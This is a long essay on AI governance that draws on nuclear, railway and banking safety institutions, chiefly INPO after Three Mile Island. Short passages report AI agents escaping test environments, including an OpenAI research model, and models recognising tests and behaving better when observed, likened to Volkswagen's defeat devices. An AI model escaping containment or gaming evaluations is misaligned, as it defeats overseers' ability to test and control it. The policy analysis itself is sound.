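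At about 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped, after workers had been trying to clear a blockage in the system that purifies the water. Pressure in the sealed loop rose because less heat was leaving it. Within seconds the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, as its designers had intended. The valve should have closed almost at once, but it stuck open. A light went out in the control room, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. In fact, it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve.

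Backup feedwater pumps had started, but the valves in their pipes were closed, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. This did little harm by itself, but it distracted them while more than a hundred alarms were going off.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor. The operators saw the level in the pressuriser climbing. They had been trained never to let that tank fill up, because without a cushion of steam the pressure can jump and damage the pipes. They switched off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other. But the level was rising because of the leak. As pressure fell, water around the fuel began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

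After more than an hour, the main circulation pumps were shaking violently because they were moving a mixture of steam and water, and the operators shut them down to prevent damage. The top of the fuel was soon uncovered. At 6.22 a.m. a newly arrived supervisor had a second valve closed behind the stuck one, which stopped the leak. It took about another hour to restore a strong flow of cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and people living nearby received, on average, less radiation than they would from a chest X-ray.

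### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators also cut back the emergency water when they saw the pressuriser filling. Jack Devanney, who writes about the economics of nuclear power, credits the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, with going against his training and working out what was happening. Derivan's crew closed the second valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor suffered no damage. They also had more time than the crew in Pennsylvania. Their reactor was new and running at only 9 per cent of full power, so its fuel gave off much less heat after shutdown.

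An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox saw how badly the Ohio event could have gone at full power. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell its customers not to cut back the emergency water too soon. A colleague worried that the new instruction might cause a different problem, and the company had still not settled the question when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island. The NRC knew about the Ohio event and did not warn the other plants either.

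President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the equipment had been good enough to have kept the accident minor, and that the main problems were with people. These problems went well beyond the mistakes of one night shift. The operators' training had hardly prepared them for a confusing accident, their control room was badly designed, and neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had a reliable way to learn from other plants. The commission also thought companies and officials had come to equate obeying the rules with being safe. It wanted stricter regulation, but told the industry it must also "set and police its own standards of excellence".

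### How INPO inspects a plant

Utility executives began planning their own inspection body within weeks of the accident, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December 1979. Every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO's first head had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of the early staff also came from the nuclear navy.

INPO's most direct response to the Davis-Besse failure was a system for sharing reports. Plants send in reports of problems, INPO's engineers pick out the ones that matter to other plants, and every member receives those with recommendations. Inspectors later check whether each plant has acted on the recommendations. INPO also accredits the programmes that train operators and maintenance workers.

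As of 2010, INPO sent a team of about twenty people to inspect each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for a year or two, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where they watched people work and put the control-room crews through simulated accidents. The visitors took good ideas back to their own plants. By 2010, about 13,000 people had served on such teams, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

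INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, and kept the grades from the public. Once a year its president met the 26 chief executives in a closed room and read out every grade. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1 and most others a 2. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain himself on the spot, and a 5, which no site had received since the late 1980s, meant a shutdown. At dinner, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants graded 1.

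The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the owners' own plants, could see INPO's grades and charged lower premiums for better ones. It also expected its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight, so leaving INPO would have been very difficult. INPO's members paid according to how many reactors they owned. Its 2010 budget of $99 million, spread over 104 reactors, came to about $950,000 per reactor.

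INPO could match industry salaries for its engineers, which a government agency could not. It reported any serious problems it found at a plant to the NRC, and companies knew that the NRC could close the plant.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the usual example of INPO's power. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards at the station were "unacceptably low", according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local campaign group. That June the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operators' errors and warned its chairman about complacency, but neither warning brought enough improvement.

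On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blames managers at the plant and at headquarters for failing to identify and correct the problem. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told the company's executives that they would not be restarting the reactors soon. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that a spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give.

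A panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February 1988 (TMIA, 2019), and other executives also lost their jobs.

The dates suggest that INPO's criticism took effect only once the government had acted, although people in the industry took the case as proof that INPO could bring down the head of a utility. INPO had been complaining for more than two years before the shutdown, and the managers had kept their jobs. They lost them only after a government order had closed the plant and forced the company to buy electricity elsewhere. INPO's criticism probably mattered a great deal at that stage, because executives who might have dismissed the NRC as ignorant of their business could hardly say the same of their peers.

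### Better plants and several possible causes

James Ellis, then head of INPO, described the industry's record to the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in August 2010. In the 1980s, he said, a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 output was around 91 per cent, and the typical reactor had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. The NRC's count of significant safety events fell from roughly one per reactor a year in the late 1980s to a few per hundred reactors a year two decades later.

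Output is a questionable measure of safety, since a company can raise it by putting off repairs. A drop in automatic shutdowns is better evidence, because each shutdown means something went wrong and tests the equipment that cools the fuel. An INPO executive told E&E News in 2026 that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At that price, seven a year would cost $70 million, many times a reactor's dues to INPO, so companies also had a commercial reason to take the inspectors' advice.

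It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every plant joined, so there are no reactors outside INPO to compare with. The NRC was also adding rules, requiring better training and control rooms, and stationing its own inspectors at every plant. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits both the tougher enforcement after 1979 and the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) looks further back and finds that the break-up of the friendly arrangement between the industry and its overseers, which dated from 1954, made plants safer.

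Experience must have helped as well, since many reactors were new in 1980 and their owners were still learning to run them. Devanney, who admires INPO's inspectors, thinks much of the rise in output came from growing demand for electricity, because utilities had built more plants than they needed. From the late 1990s many utilities also sold their reactors to companies that specialised in running them. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these sales and deregulation raised output by about 10 per cent. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not suffer after the sales and may have improved.

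Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, according to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The result is plausible, although a model cannot supply the missing comparison. INPO was doing something that the Kemeny Commission had shown to be missing, and a report of a stuck valve in Ohio could prevent an accident at a reactor in Pennsylvania. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, but nobody can reliably measure how much.

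### The hole in the reactor head

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a cavity the size of a football. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had been leaking through a crack for years and had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the water.

The warning signs had included rust-coloured deposits on the lid and clogged air filters, which staff were changing every day or two although they normally lasted for weeks. The owner, FirstEnergy, had put off making openings that would have let inspectors see the whole lid. In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year for an inspection, but then agreed to let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the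 company had heavily influenced that decision.

The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage within a year, sixty times its benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

INPO's teams had been visiting Davis-Besse for two decades, and an ignored warning from the same plant had helped to justify creating INPO. Its system for sharing reports could not help when the plant's staff had stopped asking why their own filters were clogging, and the INPO teams that visited every two years missed the problem too. Everyone may have taken the low number of shutdowns as a sign that the plant was in good order, which would have made matters worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial, though the government's inspectors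 did no better at Davis-Besse.

### INPO in 2026

Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but the newest companies are slower to join. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which Sam Altman supports, hoped to join as early as this year. An adviser to another start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a framework developed around large conventional reactors. That is a fair point about some of INPO's standards, but a weaker reason not to take part in sharing accident reports.

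The NRC is relying more on INPO. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive" than his own agency's, and has defended plans to cut inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The NRC has also lost money and staff, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The social costs of an AI-led nuclear energy renaissance* (2025). The danger is that each body will count on the other. At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism had an effect once the NRC had closed the plant, and if the NRC inspects less, it will find fewer reasons to close plants.

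Devanney, by contrast, would do without the NRC. He thinks INPO regulates plants better, but objects that big utilities control it, that it has no competitors and that it never weighs safety against cost. He wants inspection companies to compete for the plants' business, subject to the insurers' approval, as they do for merchant ships. The insurers would have to be very firm, because companies that choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones, as bond issuers did with rating agencies.

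### Hostages of each other

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the best-known explanation of why rival executives accepted inspection by their own industry in 1979. After Three Mile Island, every owner could see that another accident at any plant might end the whole industry, so a well-run company had a stake in how a badly run one trained its operators. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which members of an industry develop shared standards of conduct and feel ashamed to fall short of them in front of one another. The owners also shared liability for accidents, which gave them another reason to care about safety at one another's plants.

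Later events support the idea that nuclear companies share a reputation. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors, although few German sites face tsunamis. CNAS (2025), published by a Washington research organisation, uses this history to warn that one large AI disaster could destroy trust in the whole AI industry.

In October 2026, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj applied Rees's phrase to AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He argues that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. They should follow the nuclear industry's example, he says, and police themselves before an accident discredits them and lands them in court. He still considers government regulation essential. His examples of what could go wrong include an AI system shutting down an electricity grid or a city's water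 supply.

Bhardwaj's argument includes two ways that companies depend on each other, and they have opposite effects. The first is Rees's, in which a rival's accident would hurt everyone, so each company wants its rivals to be careful. The second is that when one company pushes ahead recklessly, the rest feel they have to follow. Utilities didn't feel this second pressure because they served different customers, so a plant in Pennsylvania had no reason to skip its maintenance if a plant in Ohio did. An AI company that believes a rival is cutting corners may want an inspectorate, but until it gets one it also has a motive to cut the same corners.

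Customers' ability to switch also weakens the first kind of dependence. Suppose six AI companies each earn $10 billion a year, and an accident at one of them makes 5 per cent of all customers give up AI. Half of the careless company's remaining customers then move to the other five. Each of those five falls to $9.5 billion but gains $0.95 billion from the switchers, so it ends up with $10.45 billion, more than it earned before the accident. On these assumptions, the careful companies lose revenue only if more than one customer in eleven gives up AI. After Three Mile Island, no other utility could take on the plant owner's customers in this way.

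One AI company's failure may affect the others more through government action than through customers' reactions. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, OpenAI also restricted its own next launch. A disaster that killed people would probably bring restrictions on every company. The companies therefore have a real common interest, which is one reason to take their planned standards body seriously. But that interest is a weaker motive than the utilities' fear just after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

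### Rivals with secrets

INPO also depended on openness between companies. An engineer from another utility could walk through a plant, read its records and copy its best ideas at no loss to the host. AI companies would struggle to allow this, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report show how closely they guard their methods.

The oil industry is a closer match for AI on this point, and it has already tried to borrow from INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers in 2010, the national commission recommended that oil companies create a similar safety body. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* found the idea intriguing but noted that drilling methods vary more than reactors do, that companies would worry about exposing proprietary information, and that cooperation between competitors raises antitrust issues, which are less of a problem for regulated utilities.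 The companies did set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but they put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for them, whereas INPO may not advocate for its industry. National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) still called for an independent organisation with no advocacy role.

Antitrust is also a concern for AI. Doctorow (2026) suspects in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* that the largest American companies would love to stop competing, and that talk of existential danger could win them permission to do so. His suspicion applies much more to an agreement to slow down together than to an exchange of accident reports, which need not mention prices or release dates.

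Accident reports are also the part of INPO's work that secrecy obstructs least. An AI company can tell its rivals that an agent escaped a test environment through a badly configured server without revealing how it trained the agent. The warning would help the rivals because they run similar agents in similar environments, much as a warning about the Davis-Besse valve would have helped everyone with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Neutral engineers could carry out the inspections that rivals cannot, and METR's staff have begun to do so.

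The private reading of grades would be harder to copy for AI companies. INPO could be frank about bad plants only because nobody in the room could profit from the information. A poor grade shamed a utility executive in front of 25 others, but the head of an AI company would hear it in front of perhaps five direct competitors, any of whom could tell a large customer.

President Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw in the White House Accord. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, calls this a fallacy because the accord has no effective enforcement, and asks who will police the companies. The NRC policed the nuclear industry, and it could close a plant for two years while the owner's peers assessed its management. If an AI standards body condemned a member's safety plan today, the member could keep selling its models.

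## What the cases share and where AI differs

Peach Bottom's owner finally heeded its peers because the government was keeping its reactors closed. The table compares the sanctions behind all nine institutions, along with four other features of each case. The delay runs from the year an expert or official identified the danger, or an inventor patented a remedy, to the first rule that bound the companies. Choosing the starting year takes some judgement.

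| Case | What prompted change | Years from known danger to binding rule | Who held the information | Sanction behind the institution | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Railroad | Head-on collision, 1841 | No public rule; the company wrote its own after the crash | The company | The employer's authority | Plausible; no earlier record to compare |
| British railway inspectors | Armagh, 1889 | 11 (1878–1889) | Companies, though inspectors published crash reports | None until 1889, then legal orders | Good for automatic brakes |
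| American couplers | A steady toll of brakemen | 20 (1873–1893), then 7 more to the last deadline | Railroads, until federal statistics appeared | Fines, lawsuits, refusal of cars | Good for injuries, weaker for deaths |
| Value at risk | Growth of banks' trading | 8 (1988–1996) | Banks | More capital, or rejection of the model | Mixed; the measure failed badly in 2007 |
| Bank examiners and model checks | Banks' reliance on models | No binding rule; guidance in 2011 | Banks, with examiners inside | Orders, fines, removal of managers | Fairly good for ordinary risk, poor for sudden failures |
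| FINRA and its predecessor | The crash of 1929 | 9 (1929–1938) | Brokers | Fines and expulsion, with the SEC above | Weak; no comparable brokers outside it |
| Split of the Atomic Energy Commission | Lost trust over reactor safety | 18 (1956–1974) | The commission and the utilities | Refusal or loss of a licence | Suggestive, from the contrast with Japan |
| Reactor Safety Study | Too few accidents to learn from | No binding limit; goals in 1986 | The commission and reactor makers | None of its own | Good for ranking dangers, poor for total risk |
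| INPO | Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2 (1977–1979), to private standards | Plants and the manufacturer | Peers' disapproval, insurance costs, closure by the NRC | Plausible; every plant joined |

Five of the cases ended in a binding law or regulation, after 8, 9, 11, 18 and 20 years, a median of 11. Companies moved much faster when an accident hurt the people who could prevent the next one, as with the Western's directors and the reactor owners who founded INPO. Brakemen and railway passengers waited longer for protection because the companies bore little of the loss when they were hurt.

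A single disaster prompted only four of these nine changes, although people often say that only a disaster produces regulation. In most of the others, officials or bankers could see a problem growing. The changes that came without a disaster were mostly less demanding, though. Banks wanted the 1996 capital rule, the 2011 guidance did not bind them, and the nuclear safety goals do not give regulators the power to close a plant. The main exception is the coupler law, which made railroads refit about a million cars even though no single crash had prompted it.

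In all nine cases, the companies, or an agency promoting them, knew more than the public did. Outsiders caught up when somebody published figures that could be checked, such as accident statistics or share prices. Outsiders do not yet have such figures for frontier AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's November assessment, and the evidence was often ambiguous even to those who saw it.

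The evidence of success is strongest for devices, such as automatic brakes and couplers, and weakest for organisations, yet most proposals for AI are modelled on the organisations. FINRA and INPO may have done a great deal of good, but their effect is hard to measure because there are no non-members to compare with their members.

### Which histories people write

Writers on governance mostly study institutions that lasted. Suppose 100 industries set up bodies to police themselves and 20 work. If historians study 15 of the 20 successes but only 5 of the 80 failures, three-quarters of the studied cases will be successes, although only a fifth of the bodies worked. Nobody can correct for this bias because the real proportions are unknown.

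The nine cases also mostly involve harm that people could see and count. An inspector could count the dead at Armagh, and the Interstate Commerce Commission could count crushed hands. A loss of privacy, or a gradual loss of human control over important decisions, leaves no such record, and an institution that prevented it would get little credit.

Hindsight affects the delays in the table too. Hutchinson's 1878 warning stands out because Armagh proved him right. Inspectors must also have warned of dangers that never led to a disaster, and a company could not know at the time which warning mattered. The failure to act was probably somewhat less obvious then than the eleven-year delay makes it seem.

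Hatz reports similar worries among scholars of nuclear history, who have only one history to learn from and cannot rerun it with different policies. Using nine cases from several industries reduces the risk of mistaking a coincidence for a pattern. But all nine are mainly British or American, and several share a regulator, so they provide fewer than nine independent tests.

### A sixfold rise in nine months

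The most common objection to using these precedents is that AI moves too fast. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. INPO opened about nine months after Three Mile Island. Over nine months, METR's estimate implies

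2^(9 ÷ 3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

so an AI inspectorate that people founded just as quickly would open to find models handling tasks nearly six times as long. Even the 79 days between Armagh and the act of 1889 would bring a rise of about 65 per cent. Over eleven years the formula gives a factor of about 100 billion, which mainly shows that nobody should extend it that far.

The trend is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change would put the sixfold rise between fivefold and sevenfold. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to more than twenty.

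The amount of progress in a sixfold rise also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The best reply to the objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed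 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a good case against treating a benchmark as a measure of what AI can do in an office. He extrapolates from METR's data to a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, at an 80 per cent success rate. He calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI found in its own work, which implies a real horizon of about 12 minutes. Some of that gap may come from comparing different kinds of task, and Anthropic has published too little for him to include it.

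Naam's figures weaken the objection but don't remove it. If ability at real work doubled only half as fast as METR's horizon, it would still grow about 2.4 times in nine months. A stronger reason for hope is that ignorance caused only part of the historical delays. Hutchinson knew in 1878 what kind of brake the railways needed. Most of the next eleven years were spent persuading companies to adopt it, and Parliament then took eleven weeks to legislate. A government that had already done the technical work could move much faster than the median, though it would have to keep redoing that work as models changed.

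### An accident that nobody can undo

Each of these industries survived its accidents and learned from them. The Three Mile Island accident ruined a reactor but left people nearby almost unharmed, and the plant's owner could take it apart to find out what had happened. If the first very large AI accident killed very many people, or left humans unable to regain control of a system, there might be no chance to reform anything afterwards.

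People can learn from smaller events instead of waiting for a disaster. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. The reactor study of the 1970s also identified small leaks as a major danger before the one at Three Mile Island. OpenAI changed its rules in 2026 after break-ins that killed nobody.

The nine cases include smaller events from which people learned too little, such as the Irish collision of 1878 and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. AI could also produce fewer useful warnings than railways did. A brake fails in much the same way on a short train as on a long one, but a model able to deceive its developers might cause no visible incidents until it was capable of causing a serious one.

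This is the most serious of the six differences. It means governments cannot rely on the usual sequence of a disaster followed by a good law, although older institutions can still be useful.

### Copies of a model

Unlike a reactor, a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains its weights can copy it and run it on as many computers as they have. Regulators cannot enforce a shutdown order on copies they cannot locate. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who find no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights.

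Copying also has advantages for safety. American railroads had to refit their cars one at a time, which took more than seven years after the 1893 law. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct every copy within hours of finding a fault, or withdraw the model just as quickly. Until then, every copy has the same fault and they can all go wrong at the same time, much as banks with similar risk models all tried to sell at once.

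How much control a regulator has over an AI model depends on who holds the weights. If the model is closed and stays secure, a regulator could have more control over it than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over a power station, because a developer can withdraw a model more easily than an owner can close and cool a reactor. If the weights are stolen or published, the regulator has almost no control. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think China will probably be able to steal the method for training the next generation of models, and perhaps the weights too. If they are right, licensing a developer gives much less protection than licensing a reactor.

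### One model, many uses

The coupler law regulated a single operation, the coupling of railway cars. A general-purpose AI model might help a nurse, a bank clerk and a burglar, and no single industry's rules cover all three.

Banking offers a partial precedent for AI law. Banks lend to every industry, but regulators can set capital rules without understanding each borrower's business. They supervise risks within the bank itself and leave borrowers such as farms and factories to other agencies. AI law could divide the work similarly, with one body checking a model for a few severe dangers and existing agencies overseeing its use in hospitals or lending.

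This works less well where the danger depends on the user's purpose. The ability to find flaws in software helps a company repair its systems, but it also helps a criminal break into them. A bank's losses show up in its accounts whatever the borrower intended, but testing an AI model cannot reveal who will use it. A general regulator could set safeguards for such abilities, but it would still need help from the police and the people who defend computer networks.

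### Machines that recognise an inspection

Some AI models, unlike the pumps in a nuclear plant, can recognise when they are being tested. AI agents also choose their own steps towards a goal, so they can reach a dangerous state by a route that nobody designed or foresaw.

Regulators have dealt before with products built to cheat tests. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia exposed the problem in 2014 by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval process. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use and review records of what agents did.

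The car software followed a fixed rule, and the engineers who wrote it could eventually explain it to investigators. If a model behaves better under observation, it may have learned to do so in training without anyone intending it. No engineer could then explain the behavior, and researchers would have to find its cause inside the model. Monitoring real use also reveals a problem only once the model is in use. That works well for polluting cars, where each day's harm is small, but poorly for an action that causes great harm the first time.

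### What atomic inspectors could verify

Railway and banking laws each applied within a single country, but AI companies in rival states compete with one another, and each government fears that restraint would help its rivals. Sam Altman has suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but it took more than a decade to establish. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called for nuclear regulation in December 1945, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), and the agency began work in July 1957.

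The agency's inspectors are good at accounting for material that a state has declared. They weigh it, seal containers and monitor stores by camera. They look above all for the loss of a "significant quantity", about enough for one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or enough for ten bombs. Accounting alone therefore cannot rule out a theft, and the inspectors must also rely heavily on the cameras and seals.

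Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were much worse at finding what a state had hidden than at checking what it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to sign it. The agency also cannot punish states. Its inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration in 1992 and reported it to the United Nations, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

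Advanced chips are the nearest AI equivalent to plutonium. Hatz describes Baker's argument that verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden plutonium. RSIS adds that criminals could use AI from any ordinary office.

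However, a missing chip matters less than missing plutonium. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If someone diverted 1 per cent of them, those 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years for the same run. Inspectors could therefore tolerate larger errors in counting chips than in counting plutonium.

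That advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. The diverted chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about nine and a half months. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so counting chips would do little to show who was using a stolen copy. An atomic agency for AI could probably verify that no state was training a very large model at a declared site, but not what people did with existing models. And a state could still hide a site, as Iraq did.

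Politics would limit it further. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. Governments that expect to win a race in AI have less reason to accept inspectors. Röhrlich notes that several early nuclear policymakers thought they could not prevent the spread of weapons. The treaty has done better than they expected, which is a reason not to dismiss an AI agreement just because it looks unlikely now.

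### Normal technology or superhuman researchers

How much these differences matter depends on what AI becomes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, set out one influential view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but companies must then build products with it, and people and organisations must change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep control throughout, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

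On this view, the railway and banking precedents become more relevant, because society has time to build institutions and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to accidents. They think drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Evidence from daily life partly supports their view. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the historian's newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes an uptake of the new tools so ordinary that it is boring.

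By contrast, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would choose them over a team of the best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters want one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the forecasts are right, an institution that takes eleven years to arrive would be too late to help.

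The forecasters' largest piece of evidence is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They were right to change their forecast after so large a surprise, but outsiders cannot see most of the evidence behind the estimate they relied on.

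The forecasts in the AI 2027 scenario have been fairly accurate so far, but a little too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's rapid rise to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Even if the forecasts were wrong by several years, institutions built as slowly as those for railways, finance and nuclear power would still arrive too late.

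*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says it is hard to find a middle ground between the two positions. But *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says the normal technology framework is correct unless there is a break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself rapidly. OpenAI is trying to build most of what rapid self-improvement would require. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028, though people still choose the company's research priorities.

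The two camps also rely on evidence about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how technology spreads through offices and factories, while the forecasters describe what happens inside a few laboratories. Slow adoption gives society time to deal with lost jobs or biased lending decisions, but it doesn't protect against a hacker, who needs only one copy of a model, or against a research model that escapes during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July before any customer had it. Older institutions are much better suited to harms that grow with adoption than to harms that start in a laboratory.

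### Borrowing a function

The comparison can still be useful despite these differences. Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful without a close match between technologies, and the same applies here. She adds that learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. But that lesson would not be enough for a government that sets up an AI agency modelled on an atomic one, because it needs the agency to work.

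Whether a function works in another industry depends on whether the condition that made it effective also holds there. Sharing accident reports should carry over well, because AI companies run similar agents, as nuclear plants ran similar reactors. Accounting for material works when great harm requires a large quantity of it. Training a frontier model requires a large quantity of computing hardware, but running a stolen one does not. The power to close a plant carries over only to hosted models, because a regulator has no equivalent facility to close once a model has been downloaded.

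These conditions can also change while people are still debating them. Hatz observes that scholars have already shifted their comparisons from the scientists of the 1940s to later treaties and regulators, and that the most relevant analogy might change faster than researchers can study it. For example, chip inspections would reveal less each year as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips.
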